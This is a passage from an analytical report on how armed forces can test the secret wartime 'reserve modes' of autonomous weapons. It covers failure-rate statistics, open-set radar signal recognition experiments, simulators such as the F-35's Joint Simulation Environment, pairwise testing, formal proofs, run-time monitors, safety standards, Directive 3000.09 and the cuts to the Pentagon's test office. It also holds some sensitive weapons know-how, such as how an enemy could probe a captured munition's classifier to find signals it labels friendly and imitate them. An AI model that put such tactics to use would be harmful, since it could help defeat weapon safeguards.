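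| 10% | 29 | 8 | 31 | 54 |
| 1% | 299 | 83 | 326 | 569 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 830 | 3,270 | 5,710 |

Nuclear engineers have tested on the largest of these scales. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, the protection system at Britain's Sizewell B power station went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claimed failure rate of 0.1%. A force could do the same if it could simulate its reserve mode realistically in closed trials.

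The reply is strongest when a failure only wastes a shot or leaves an aircraft no better protected than before. It is much weaker when the weapon may attack its own side, because friendly aircraft can greatly outnumber enemy missiles, as they did over Iraq in 2003. Showing that the risk of a mistaken attack is no higher than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failure-free trials with friendly signals, including any reserve modes that friendly forces plan to use. A force therefore needs separate limits for the two kinds of error, and the stricter limit will probably determine how much testing an autonomous weapon needs.

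A force could also build up its evidence during the war. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) analyses this approach for self-driving vehicles, where a small early deployment limits the risk while safe operation gradually justifies a larger one. Ten munitions launched on the first night would provide better evidence about real signals than any secret test, but they would also give the enemy its first recording of the mode before the other 490 were launched.

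## Experiments with signal recognition on unseen modes

An autonomous weapon that homes on radars must label each signal it receives, and researchers increasingly train neural networks to do this. No statistical bound covers an untested kind of signal, but researchers can leave some kinds out of training and see how the network labels them. The results apply to reserve modes only by analogy. In *Contrasting Time-Frequency Representations for Unknown Waveform Detection*, Wei, Saha and colleagues (2025) cite the need to identify "war-reserve" waveforms as one reason for their work, but they trained their networks on civilian signals such as Bluetooth.

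### Why a new signal gets an old label

During training, a network processes thousands of labelled recordings and adjusts its internal values until it labels most of them correctly. For each later signal, it computes a score for every class in the training data. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into percentages:

share of class i = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score) over all classes)

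Suppose the classes are a hostile radar, a friendly radar and a weather radar. A clear recording of the hostile radar might score 6, 2 and 1, which softmax converts to 98% for "hostile". The friendly radar then switches to a reserve mode and scores 3, −1 and −2. Every score is three points lower, so the signal is a worse match for all three classes. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the result is again 98% "hostile". The percentages must add up to 100, and the classifier has no class for "none of these".

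The scores may not fall on an unseen mode. If the hostile radar in the training data had shorter pulse intervals than the others, a friendly reserve mode with even shorter intervals could score higher for "hostile" than the hostile radar itself.

*Physically Consistent Risk Calibration for Open-World Alarm Filtering* measured this effect in a network that classifies disturbances along an optical fibre. The network labelled 99.9% of known disturbances correctly, with an average confidence of 97.5%. Climbing was missing from its training data, and the network almost always labelled it as walking, with an average confidence of 97.6%. No confidence threshold could have separated climbing from the known disturbances. *The Intelligent Evolution of Radar Signal Deinterleaving*, a review of methods for sorting radar pulses, warns that unknown radar signals can likewise end up in the most similar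 known category.

Open-set recognition aims to label known classes correctly and reject everything else as unknown. One approach measures how far a signal lies from the typical members of its nearest class. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) applies this to drones' radio signals and rejects any signal whose distance exceeds the class average by more than three standard deviations. If the distances follow a normal distribution, the rule wrongly rejects about one known signal in 740. It does not limit how many unknown signals are accepted as known, because that depends on signals the designers do not have.

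### Known radars in unfamiliar conditions

A network can fail even when every radar it meets was in its training data. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Radar Emitter Recognition in Changing Environments with Domain Generalization*, simulated ten radars that differed in the intervals between their pulses. They trained networks on sequences with 20% of the pulses missing and four false pulses for every ten real ones that remained, then tested them in four conditions:

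| Pulses missing | False pulses per ten real ones | Ordinary network | Wu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 85.6% | 92.7% |
| 20% (as in training) | 4 | 92.5% | 94.0% |
| 30% | 6 | 73.2% | 86.5% |
| 50% | 8 | 48.2% | 72.6% |

The ordinary network also did worse when the signals were cleaner than in training. It had presumably learned the usual pattern of errors along with the radars, so any change in that pattern worsened its performance. Such a difference between the training data and the data encountered in use is called distribution shift.

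Wu and colleagues reduced the loss by randomly adding, removing and shifting pulses during training. They avoided changing the pulse interval itself, because a different interval would indicate a different radar. That is sensible for ordinary recognition, but a reserve mode may change that interval. This training prepares a network for a damaged version of a familiar signal, but not for a new signal from a familiar radar.

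*RadarML* (White, Hosford and Ritchie, 2026) provides better data, with recordings of 12 types of radar pulse transmitted through the air in a chamber that absorbs reflections. The researchers varied frequency, bandwidth and pulse length to produce 624 combinations, then sent each one 1,000 times and recorded it on three receiver channels, which gave about 1.9 million recordings. Their example network learns all 12 types, so it doesn't test whether a network can reject types it hasn't seen. But other researchers can now leave the same types out of training and compare their methods on real transmissions.

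A receiver might also recognise a radar in a reserve mode by small flaws in its hardware, which affect whatever it transmits. In *BladeSEI*, White, Jones and colleagues (2026) tried to tell apart 12 radio transmitters of the same model, all from one batch. Their best network was almost perfect when the signal was about 300 times as strong as the noise, but close to guessing when the two were equally strong. They trained and tested it on one receiver channel in one session, and on each of two waveforms separately. To identify a radar in a reserve mode, a receiver would have to recognise the same flaws in a new waveform, and the team has not yet reported such a test.

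Another difficulty is that every munition in a stock carries its own receiver. According to *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), most methods for rejecting unknown transmitters have been tested on the same receiver or under only slight changes, and may become unreliable on a new one.

### Rejecting signals left out of training

The most informative recent experiment, reported in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Abstain on Unseen Radio Signals* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), used communication signals. The researchers took 11 types of modulation, the ways a radio wave can carry information, and left two to five of them out of training. They compared 18 existing methods with their own, which gives a small language model the signal and a list of possible answers, including "unknown".

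The table compares their method with two other recent systems. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on known signals before rejecting any signals, and measured the rejection rate with the system accepting 95% of known signals.

| Experiment | Known signals labelled correctly | Unseen signals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, two types unseen | 96.6% | 44% |
| Zhang and colleagues, three types unseen | 98.0% | 29% |
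| Zhang and colleagues, four types unseen | 97.7% | 58% |
| Zhang and colleagues, five types unseen | 93.3% | 10% |
| Xu and colleagues, individual radars | 91.8% | 88% |
| Al-Jarrah and Alsusa, drones, radios and radars | Over 80% in every class | 100% |

A system's accuracy on known signals poorly predicts how it treats unknown ones. In Zhang and colleagues' test with three unseen signal types, the 11 methods that worked directly on radio samples all labelled 96–98% of known signals correctly, but the share of unseen signals they accepted as known ranged from 71% to almost 100%.

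Performance also varied between tests. When five signal types were missing, one rival method accepted only 31% of unseen signals, while the new method accepted 90%. The rival's figure rose to 92% when three types were missing. Zhang and colleagues attribute their method's poor result to a badly placed threshold. The method still ranked most known signals above most unseen ones, but the researchers had to set the threshold using only known signals, as the designers of a real receiver would.

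Similarity between known and unseen signals explains much of the variation. QPSK shifts a radio wave between four phases, and 8PSK between eight. With QPSK in the training data and 8PSK left out, the network matched 98.8% of 8PSK signals to QPSK, and the scores meant to separate known from unseen signals did slightly worse than chance. When Zhang and colleagues removed QPSK from training as well, an 8PSK signal scored as less familiar than a known one about 90% of the time. A reserve mode that differs only slightly from an everyday mode may therefore be harder to notice than a completely new one. Confusing the two may be harmless or even useful if both belong to the same radar, but it is dangerous if the similar signal belongs to the other side.

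The experiment also shows that a model can do well in practice with simulated unknowns and still do poorly on signals it has never seen. During training, Zhang and colleagues sometimes removed a known signal's type from the list of answers, making "unknown" the right answer. Versions of the model without prior language training got this right about 98% of the time. But when they had to rank known signals above truly unseen ones, they succeeded only 58–66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They had learned to identify the signal and check whether its name was on the list. Testers who use familiar signals as stand-ins for reserve modes could be misled in the same way unless they keep those signals out of training altogether.

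*Semi-Global Attention and Inter-Class Multi-constraint...* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with signals from three individual radars, though a threat library would contain far more. The network correctly identified 97.6% of known signals without the option of rejection. With that option, it rejected 88% of unknown signals, but its accuracy on known ones fell to 91.8%. *Identification of Radar Signals from the Spectrogram with Open-Set Deep Learning* (Scholl, 2025) reports 97% accuracy in classifying 50 radar emitters and also tests two techniques for detecting unknown ones.

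*Conditional-Hierarchical Open-Set Deep Learning for Robust Radio Signals Intelligence* (Al-Jarrah and Alsusa, 2026) reports the perfect score: its system rejected all 1,200 unknown samples and only 0.5% of known ones. If those 1,200 successes were independent, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on missed unknowns at 0.25%, but only for unknowns like those in the test. The difference from Zhang and colleagues' result probably has more to do with how much the unknown signals differed from the known ones than with the quality of the two systems.

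Even when a recogniser correctly labels a signal "unknown", that does not determine what the weapon should do. A munition looking for radars to attack can ignore the signal, though it will miss some targets. A jammer protecting an aircraft may have to respond, because the unknown signal could be guiding a missile. The same recogniser may therefore need a different threshold in each system.

### How laboratory signals differ from reserve modes

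None of these researchers had a real reserve mode to test. Wu and colleagues note that public radar data is rare because emitters are confidential, so they simulated theirs. Al-Jarrah and Alsusa generated their radar and communication signals in software but used real recordings of drones. The *RadarML* and *BladeSEI* signals are real transmissions, but they were recorded in a chamber, without hills, rain or competing transmitters.

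The unseen signals in these experiments are mostly textbook types that the researchers chose for convenience or to vary the difficulty. An enemy chooses a reserve mode to confuse the recognition system, and might make it resemble a civilian radar. Wei and colleagues found that the choice of signal matters even without an opponent. A network that analysed how signals changed over time did well on one group of three communication standards and badly on another, while a network that analysed their frequencies did better on the second group. A designer who chooses the method that works best on known signals may therefore get poorer results on the enemy's reserve mode.

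However, armed forces have advantages that these researchers lack. They hold large collections of secret recordings, and a weapon can combine a signal with its direction, its location and data from other sensors. A network that mistakes a new signal for a hostile radar does less harm if the weapon also checks whether the signal comes from behind friendly lines. The published rejection rates describe the recogniser alone, so a complete weapon might perform better than they suggest, or worse against a determined enemy.

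### Enemy secrets and friendly secrets

An enemy's reserve mode is missing from the training data because nobody on the developers' side has recorded it. The developers can train the network on guesses about the mode or try to make it reject signals it does not recognise, but they cannot test the result against the real signal before the war.

Training data may lack a friendly reserve mode even though its owners have perfect recordings of it, because the recordings are too secret to share with the developers. *Convolutional Neural Network Approach for Emitter Association using Channel Identification* (2024) describes using deep learning to sort signals into friend and foe. The gap matters most for networks that do this, because they may match the friendly mode to a hostile signal.

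The closest match can change even when the friendly data stay the same. Zhang and colleagues ran four tests, removing more types from training each time. The network matched one unseen type, QAM16, mainly to 8PSK in the first test, QPSK in the second, PAM4 in the third and CPFSK in the fourth. Similarly, a developer who adds an enemy radar to the training data, or deletes one, could turn a harmless mistake about a secret friendly mode into a dangerous one, so a check made before the update would no longer be valid.

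Unlike the first gap, this one has a remedy. Staff with the right clearance could run the finished network on the secret recordings and tell the developers only whether it passed. They would have to repeat the test after every update, and a failure would be hard to repair without revealing something about the signal. Including the mode in the training data would be simpler, but an enemy who recovered an unexploded munition could then feed signals into its network, look for those it labels friendly, and imitate them.

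An ally's reserve mode combines both problems. Recordings of it exist, but the weapon's owner may not have them or even know about the mode. The ally would have to run the test itself, so the owner would have to hand over the network or the weapon.

### Noticing that an enemy has changed

A new mode also affects decisions that come after recognition. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, addressed this wider problem in its SAIL-ON programme, which aimed to develop AI that can cope with novelty. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) applies the programme's ideas to a simulated air attack. An AI agent controls a fighter jet that has to destroy an ammunition store defended by two missile launchers. It succeeds as long as the missiles' range stays the same. When the range increases, the agent does not detect the change and keeps sending aircraft,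 which the missiles shoot down.

SAIL-ON researchers sorted novelties into eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. A longer missile range is a change to an agent, a launcher that becomes mobile is a new action, and a compromised sensor that sends false data is a new interaction. A reserve mode could appear at any of these three levels. The list helps in planning tests, because a force that varied only the enemy's signals would miss changes in how the enemy uses them.

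In the simulated attack, an agent scores 1 for destroying the store without losses, 0.5 for avoiding losses but leaving the store intact, and 0 otherwise. Chadwick and colleagues treat 0.5 as a sign that the agent detected the novelty, but an agent that always turned back would earn the same score. They also planned to measure how often agents detect novelty correctly and how many encounters detection takes. These measures would expose an agent that always turned back if the tests included battles in which nothing had changed.

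Counting encounters makes sense for an agent that fights a series of battles, though one that detects a new missile range after three encounters may have lost three aircraft by then. The count is less reassuring for munitions launched together, because all of them may be committed before anything can be learned from the first failure.

Chadwick and colleagues planned more complex scenarios and suggested that the work could later be used in uncrewed systems. Signal researchers have since worked on a smaller scale on the same tasks of detecting, describing and adapting to novelty. The drone recogniser with the three-standard-deviation rule collects the signals it rejects and groups them into possible new classes. This could shorten the wait for a new library entry, but grouping signals doesn't identify who sent them, so someone still has to decide whether the new class is hostile.

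### Equipment that invents its own responses

In cognitive electronic warfare, equipment reprograms itself in flight. According to *Novel Approach for the Recognition and Prediction of Multi-Function Radar Behaviours*, cognitive electronic warfare concentrates on what a radar is doing and what it will do next. Radars are also becoming more flexible. According to *Semi-Supervised Radar Work Mode Recognition Based on Contrastive Learning*, modern multifunction radars use programmable settings to generate many slightly different modes.

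This makes it hard to test modes one by one. The *RadarML* recordings cover 624 combinations of a few settings. Adding 20 choices of pulse interval would raise the total to 12,480, not counting any changes the radar makes in response to a jammer. A system that invents waveforms has no complete list to test, so a lack of failures with earlier waveforms is only indirect evidence about new ones.

Testers therefore have to judge how the system learns, including which settings it may change and how far, what it counts as success, and how quickly one result can alter its behaviour. Success is particularly hard to measure for a jammer. If an enemy radar stops transmitting, the jamming may have worked, or the crew may have switched the radar off to move it. A system that counts every shutdown as a success could learn a useless technique, and an enemy that understood this could deliberately train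 it to do so.

Learning new types of jamming can also make a system worse at recognizing old ones. *Multi-task Open-set Radar Jamming Recognition Based on Convolutional Prototype Network* (2026) presents a system that replays a few examples of old types while it learns new ones, to avoid forgetting them. Testers would have to check the old types again after each round of learning and restart any count of failure-free trials.

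A force could let the system learn between missions but stop it from learning in flight. Engineers could then test a fixed program before each mission, but the system would lose the ability to learn a response to a new signal within seconds or minutes, which is the main reason for wanting a system that learns.

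## Testing without revealing the mode: chambers, simulators, proofs and monitors

Engineers can test a secret mode despite peacetime limits on transmissions, either by running it where no outsider can receive the signal or by examining its code without transmitting. Public accounts of these methods cover ordinary equipment and don't identify any reserve mode tested this way, so they apply to reserve modes by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because a chamber or a proof works the same way for a secret setting as for an everyday one.

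### Chambers and simulated signals

An anechoic chamber is a room whose walls absorb radio waves, so a transmitter inside behaves almost as it would in open space. Metal shielding keeps the signal from escaping. Shielding of 100 decibels lets through only one ten-billionth of the power. Some chambers are big enough for a bomber, so engineers can switch on a reserve mode using the aircraft's own transmitter and antennas, measure the signal, and check whether it interferes with other equipment on board.

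The main limit of a chamber is its size. In a chamber 75 metres long, an echo from the far end returns after half a microsecond, whereas an echo from an aircraft 50 kilometres away takes 333 microseconds. Engineers have to create the longer delay electronically and simulate any hills, rain and competing transmitters they want to include. A chamber test can show that a radar transmits the right waveform, but it is weaker evidence that the radar will find an aircraft in a crowded battle.

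In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a signal generator feeds pulses into the real receiver or computer, often through a cable. This works well for finding load and timing faults. The imaginary radar whose reserve mode sends pulses ten times as fast could run on a bench for a week, and a buffer that overflowed after 30 hours would show up. Such a test would have caught Ariane 5's overflow. But a cable bypasses the antenna, and a simulated enemy reacts only as its programmers expect.

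Good models of enemy equipment are scarce. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* reports that recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that US intelligence agencies had validated. It also warns that rivals are developing weapons faster than the United States can build detailed, validated models of them. Although the office was arguing for more investment, a count of two is strong evidence of a shortage.

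Testers must also keep simulated signals separate from real ones. *Machine Failing* describes how, in 1979, data from a training tape entered US missile warning computers and produced a false report of a major Soviet attack. A force that rehearses its crisis configuration on operational equipment runs a similar risk.

### The F-35's simulator

The Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) at Patuxent River, Maryland, lets pilots fly simulated F-35s together against modern air defences. The "F-35-in-a-box" model represents the aircraft, and other models represent enemy and friendly systems. DOT&E recommends expanding the JSE for tests and training that are impossible on the main US ranges for technical and security reasons. The JSE is therefore one of the likelier places to try a crisis configuration with many aircraft.

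According to DOT&E's *Director's Introduction*, the simulator supplied the final 42% of the mission trials required for the F-35's initial operational tests. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* breaks down these 64 trials: 22 against cruise missiles, 11 defending against enemy aircraft, and 31 combining attacks on aircraft, air defences and other targets. The trials included modern threats that were not available on outdoor ranges.

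Officials had to accredit the simulator, or formally accept it for a particular purpose, before the trials could count. They did so "with limitations" on 1 September 2023, when it still had 65 known deficiencies, including some in the models of the F-35, the battlefield and enemy systems. DOT&E examined the measures for limiting their effects and judged that the tests would be adequate. The Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center reports that the last trial took place on 21 September. It is hard to tell from the count alone how serious the deficiencies were, and the full report on the tests is secret.

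Douglas Schmidt and Nickolas Guertin, the last two directors of DOT&E before the 2025 cuts, use the JSE as a case study in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (2026), written with John Robert. They call the finished simulator a "gold standard", but say its developers underestimated the work, abandoned the first design and started again. By the time the simulator was ready, manufacturers had built more than 1,000 F-35s, and correcting faults had become more expensive.

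Accreditation also goes out of date when the aircraft changes. In its report for fiscal 2024, DOT&E expected the simulator to be accredited for the next software version, 30R08, in fiscal 2026. By March 2026, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the target had slipped to early fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The software first flew in December 2021, so even on the new schedule, an accredited simulator would come nearly five years later.

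The same software shows why earlier tests need repeating. During fiscal 2025, test teams filed 17 deficiency reports on it, many about functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E saw this as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing (rerunning earlier tests after a change). A software change could also break an unused reserve mode without anyone noticing.

### Conditions that tests leave out

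DOT&E says the JSE still needs more aircraft, emitters and weapons to simulate a "night one" fight against a strong opponent. More money could fill those gaps, but no simulator can include an enemy mode that nobody knows about. Engineers can only guess at such a mode and vary their guesses. They might run a jammer against a thousand versions of an enemy radar, each with a different pulse pattern, to see how wrong a guess could be before the jammer failed. The real mode might still differ in a way that none of those versions included.

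In *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014), Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology, examined how operating conditions differ between tests and combat. *Machine Failing* cites her as having shown that missile defences need "vastly different software settings" for field tests and real use. If so, a successful field test would be poor evidence about the settings used in war. But Slayton's article does not show that engineers load one set of values for a test and another for combat.

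Slayton argues that software proven in one setting can't be assumed to work in another. In her example, the computers of six F-22 fighters crashed in 2007 when the planes crossed the International Date Line on the way from Hawaii to Japan. Restarting did not help, and the pilots followed their refuelling aircraft back to Hawaii. Engineers fixed the fault within 48 hours, which would have been far too late in a battle.

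Slayton identifies three ways in which missile defence tests differ from combat. Real targets behave less predictably. The Patriot intercepted six targets on the test range before the 1991 Gulf War, but by the count she uses, it missed at least 28 of 29 Scuds in the war, largely because the missiles broke up and spiralled as they fell. Test crews also know to within a few hours when a target will arrive, and there are fewer friendly aircraft in the sky around them.

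A closed test could correct two of these differences by keeping a crew waiting for days and filling a simulated sky with airliners and friendly fighters. The enemy's behaviour is much harder to reproduce, and it matters most for a reserve mode. Slayton concludes that only combat can prove a missile defence. By that sensible standard, every unused mode is unproven, but a commander still has to decide whether a mode that has passed demanding closed tests is more likely to work than one that has not.

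### Ten systems and 1,024 configurations

Even known settings can combine in too many ways to test. If ten systems each have a peace setting and a war setting, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. Testing one a day in a many-aircraft simulator would take almost three years.

Many faults involve only one or two settings. In a NASA database application, researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, found that a single setting triggered 67% of failures, and one or two settings triggered 93%. Pairwise testing therefore uses a set of runs that together cover four combinations for every pair of systems: both in peace settings, both in war settings, and each in a war setting while the other is in a peace setting. For ten systems, six runs are enough. In the table, P means a peace setting and W a war setting.

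| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | P |
| 2 | W | W | W | W | W | W | P | P | P | P |
| 3 | W | W | W | P | P | P | W | W | W | P |
| 4 | W | P | P | W | W | P | W | W | P | W |
| 5 | P | W | P | W | P | W | W | P | W | W |
| 6 | P | P | W | P | W | W | P | W | W | W |

Every system is in its war setting in three of the last five runs. Any two sets of three runs out of five must overlap, so any two systems are in their war settings together at least once. No two systems have the same three runs, so each is also in its war setting in at least one run when the other is not. The first run covers the case where both are in their peacetime settings.

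The most obvious omission from the six runs is a test with all ten systems in their war settings, which is the configuration the force intends to use in a crisis. Testers should add it as a seventh run.

Pairwise testing can also miss faults that need three settings. Suppose A is a radar, F a jammer and I a data link, and messages arrive late only when all three are in war settings. None of the six runs includes that combination. Together, the runs cover 660 of the 960 possible combinations of three systems' settings. A different set of just 12 runs would cover all 960.

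Timing is harder to cover. Ten systems can switch to their war settings in 3,628,800 orders, and a fault may appear only if the radar switches before the library that identifies it. Pairwise tests also treat "war setting" as a single condition, although it may include hundreds of values. One clean run of a configuration is weak evidence of how often it fails. Even if the six runs were a fair sample of wartime use, the method behind the 3/n bound would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 39%.

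### What a proof can establish

In a formal proof, engineers write down exactly what a program should do, then show mathematically that it always does so under stated assumptions. The proof can cover every input of a given kind, including inputs nobody has tried, and it doesn't require transmitting any signals.

Suppose the imaginary radar's processor needs at most 80 microseconds to handle a pulse, and pulses are always at least 100 microseconds apart. If the processor is free when a pulse arrives, it finishes at least 20 microseconds before the next one, so it is free again. If it starts free, no pulse ever has to wait, however long the radar runs and whatever pattern it uses. Testing could not show this directly, because with 20 possible intervals there are 20⁸, or 25.6 billion, patterns of eight pulses.

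The proof assumes that the processor finishes within 80 microseconds. If a hot processor slows down and needs 120, the proof's logic is still correct, but the radar can fall behind. Engineers therefore have to test the assumptions on real hardware. A proof also can't show whether the specification is right or whether the new pulse pattern will defeat an enemy jammer.

Larger programs can also be proved correct. In 2009 Australian researchers proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, matched its specification. They assumed the compiler and hardware worked correctly. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on tools that later projects could reuse. A reserve mode's timing and memory use would be good subjects for such a proof.

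A neural network that recognises radars is harder to verify by mathematical proof, because nobody can define exactly how a hostile radar looks to a receiver. Engineers can prove narrower properties, for instance that small errors in measuring a particular known signal never change its label. Even with such a proof, the network could still mislabel a friendly reserve mode with high confidence.

### Monitors that overrule the weapon

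A run-time monitor is a simpler, separately checked program that watches a complex one and overrides it when it goes outside set limits. On a loitering munition, a monitor could block attacks outside a set area, after a set time, or on any emitter behind friendly lines. It needs reliable data on the time and the positions of the munition and the emitter, but no information about how the reserve mode works.

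This makes monitors useful against faults nobody foresaw. Engineers can also test the monitor with everyday settings, because its rules stay the same in war. But it can't catch an error that stays within the limits it enforces. A munition that mistakes a civilian radar inside the permitted area for a hostile one would pass all three checks.

Monitors also lose much of their value if they share inputs with the program they check. Suppose a targeting program selects a wrong target once in 1,000 engagements, and a monitor misses one such error in 100. If the two fail independently, a wrong attack gets through once in 100,000 engagements. But if half of the targeting errors come from false navigation data that the monitor also uses, the monitor misses all of those, and a wrong attack gets through about once in 2,000 engagements. Enemy jamming of satellite navigation could cause such errors.

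If the monitor's limits fit only peacetime behaviour, it may block a reserve mode that is working properly, but limits wide enough for anything the mode might do offer little protection. The best limits for an unfamiliar mode probably restrict what the weapon may attack and leave it more freedom in how it transmits.

### Standards for code that does not normally run

The aviation software standard DO-178C distinguishes dead code, which is left in a program by mistake, from deactivated code, which is there on purpose but does not run in some or all configurations. If no current aircraft configuration uses a piece of deactivated code, the standard requires developers to show that it cannot run by accident. If some configurations use it, developers must set up those configurations and test the code in them as thoroughly as the rest of the program.

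A reserve mode resembles the second case, since it is meant to run after a particular order. But developers should also meet the requirement for the first case in peacetime, because an accidental transmission could reveal the mode or disrupt friendly equipment. They should test the order that activates the mode too. Knight Capital's forgotten function was harmless until someone reused the flag that switched it on.

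Weapon standards are harder to reconcile with dormant modes. The US armed forces' joint handbook on software safety advises against leaving unused executable code in operational programs. Following that advice would mean loading a reserve mode only when a crisis began, which makes a missing or mismatched version more likely. Installing it earlier avoids the rush but leaves unused code on the weapon. Either choice is defensible, provided engineers test the exact combination of software that will be used in war.

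The US military safety standard MIL-STD-882E puts software in its most demanding control category if the software controls hazardous equipment and nobody can intervene in time to prevent an accident. If a failure of such software could kill someone, developers must analyse its requirements, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. A reserve mode that removes an operator's chance to object could move a weapon's software into this category, even if the mode changes only a single value.

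Developers already routinely deactivate functions on the F-35. They disabled combat functions that older F-35s had so that the software would run reliably on new computers. By September 2025, manufacturers had delivered 158 aircraft with the new computers, and DOT&E counted none of them as combat-capable. Nothing suggests that the disabled functions were reserve modes, but switching them back on requires the same kind of test as a reserve mode would, because functions that worked on the older aircraft may not work on the new hardware.

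### Keeping the secret in the values

Designers can avoid some dormant code by putting the secret in values that everyday code reads. Encrypted radios already do this, running the same program every day with a changing secret key. A radar could use ordinary pulse patterns in peacetime and load a secret pattern for war. Crews would then run most of the code for years, and engineers could repair it without revealing the pattern.

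DO-178C covers a similar arrangement in aircraft. It lets developers check a parameter file separately from the program that reads it, but only if they have shown that the program handles every file within defined limits correctly and responds safely to files outside them. This is a higher standard than showing that the program works with the current values.

The program therefore has to check the wartime values before using them. If engineers have tested pulse intervals between 100 and 1,000 microseconds, the program should reject an interval of 10 microseconds. Without that check, engineers would be wrong to rely on the program's peacetime record, just as it was wrong to rely on Ariane 4's record for Ariane 5.

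The program has to check combinations of values as well as each value on its own. Suppose a radar accepts pulses as long as 20 microseconds and intervals as short as 100 microseconds. A 20-microsecond pulse every 1,000 microseconds keeps the transmitter on for 2% of the time. The same pulse every 100 microseconds keeps it on for 20%, which would overheat a transmitter designed for 10%, even though both values are within their ranges.

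A range check also misses wrong values that fall within the permitted range. If a friendly radar uses an interval of 120 microseconds and someone enters 210, the file passes. Comparing the file with a recording of the real signal in a secure laboratory would catch that mistake. Someone other than the person who typed the number should make the comparison.

This design weakens secrecy, because an enemy who captures the equipment can learn which values it accepts, and one who listens in peacetime can learn how it uses them. Wide limits reveal less about the chosen value but require more testing. The design also works only when a new value is enough to surprise the enemy. If the advantage comes from a new way of processing echoes, engineers need new code, and some of it will stay unused until war.

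### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, and realistic tests during development and in operational conditions. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must work as expected against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. They must also finish an engagement within the time and area that commanders intended. If they can't, they must stop or ask an operator. A run-time monitor is one way to meet that last requirement.

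The directive's rules on retesting fit reserve modes quite well. After a weapon passes its initial operational tests, developers must retest its software following changes to make sure its critical safety features still work. They must identify any new operating states and test each new or revised state further as appropriate. Changing how the weapon moves between states may require new operational tests of the whole system. A switch from peace to war settings seems to be a change of this kind, although the directive does not mention reserve modes.

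The word "appropriate" lets testers spend little time on a harmless change, but an office in a hurry could also use it to approve a dangerous one. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (2023), an ethics paper, argues that developers must decide when changed parameters effectively produce a new weapon that needs testing from the beginning. It gives no threshold, but a reasonable one would be any change that takes a value outside its tested range or alters what the weapon may attack.

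The directive also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures can trigger a new review. The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. Such a need is most likely to arise when a force wants to activate its reserve modes, so it is safest to hold the senior review years earlier.

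### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Under the directive, DOT&E evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met the testing standards. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. Schmidt and Guertin (2025) write in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* that the office's resources were cut by 80%.

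*Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the decision was at least partly a response to the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a planned US missile defence system. Because the sources are unnamed, this is weaker evidence than the written order. The two explanations are compatible, since an official who thought oversight was delaying weapons might have objected most strongly to oversight of a favoured programme.

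GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests of 173 weapon programmes. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports a warning that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in their effectiveness and ability to survive. Commanders could not plan around these shortfalls because nobody would have recorded them.

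Secret programmes may be especially likely to get too little oversight. GAO suggested considering whether DOT&E needs an explicit duty to oversee programmes outside the main category of large acquisitions, including classified ones. It also asked whether the office needs more secure workspace for them. Even a reserve mode in a large programme that DOT&E oversees may get little attention if few of the remaining staff have the right clearance or a secure room to read the results in.

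In August 2026 the office also removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Those reports had disclosed the 65 deficiencies in the F-35's simulator and the functions that stopped working after updates. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation for the removal. Secret tests need not be affected, but outsiders will find it harder to notice if testing gets worse.

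None of this shows that the cuts have caused a particular weapon to fail, and many of the F-35's problems began before them. Other parts of the test workforce have also lost people, and the damage there is easier to measure. For example, the F-35's cyber test team planned nine tests in fiscal 2025 and completed three, mainly because of staff losses.

### How fast to test

The case for speed is strong when a weapon is already late. During each extra month of testing, crews fly without an improvement that might have saved them. Tests can also become obsolete. If a simulator takes nearly five years to catch up with an aircraft's software, the enemy radars in it may no longer resemble the real ones. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former officials said the cuts could get weapons into service faster, but they worried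 about losing independent oversight.

To save time, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) proposes combining tests by contractors, developers and operational testers, so that each group can use the others' data. DOT&E also wants testers involved early, when faults are cheaper to correct, and insists that engineers keep comparing simulators with physical tests. For a reserve mode, this could mean collecting evidence from the first chamber test onwards, instead of waiting for one large trial that might never be approved.

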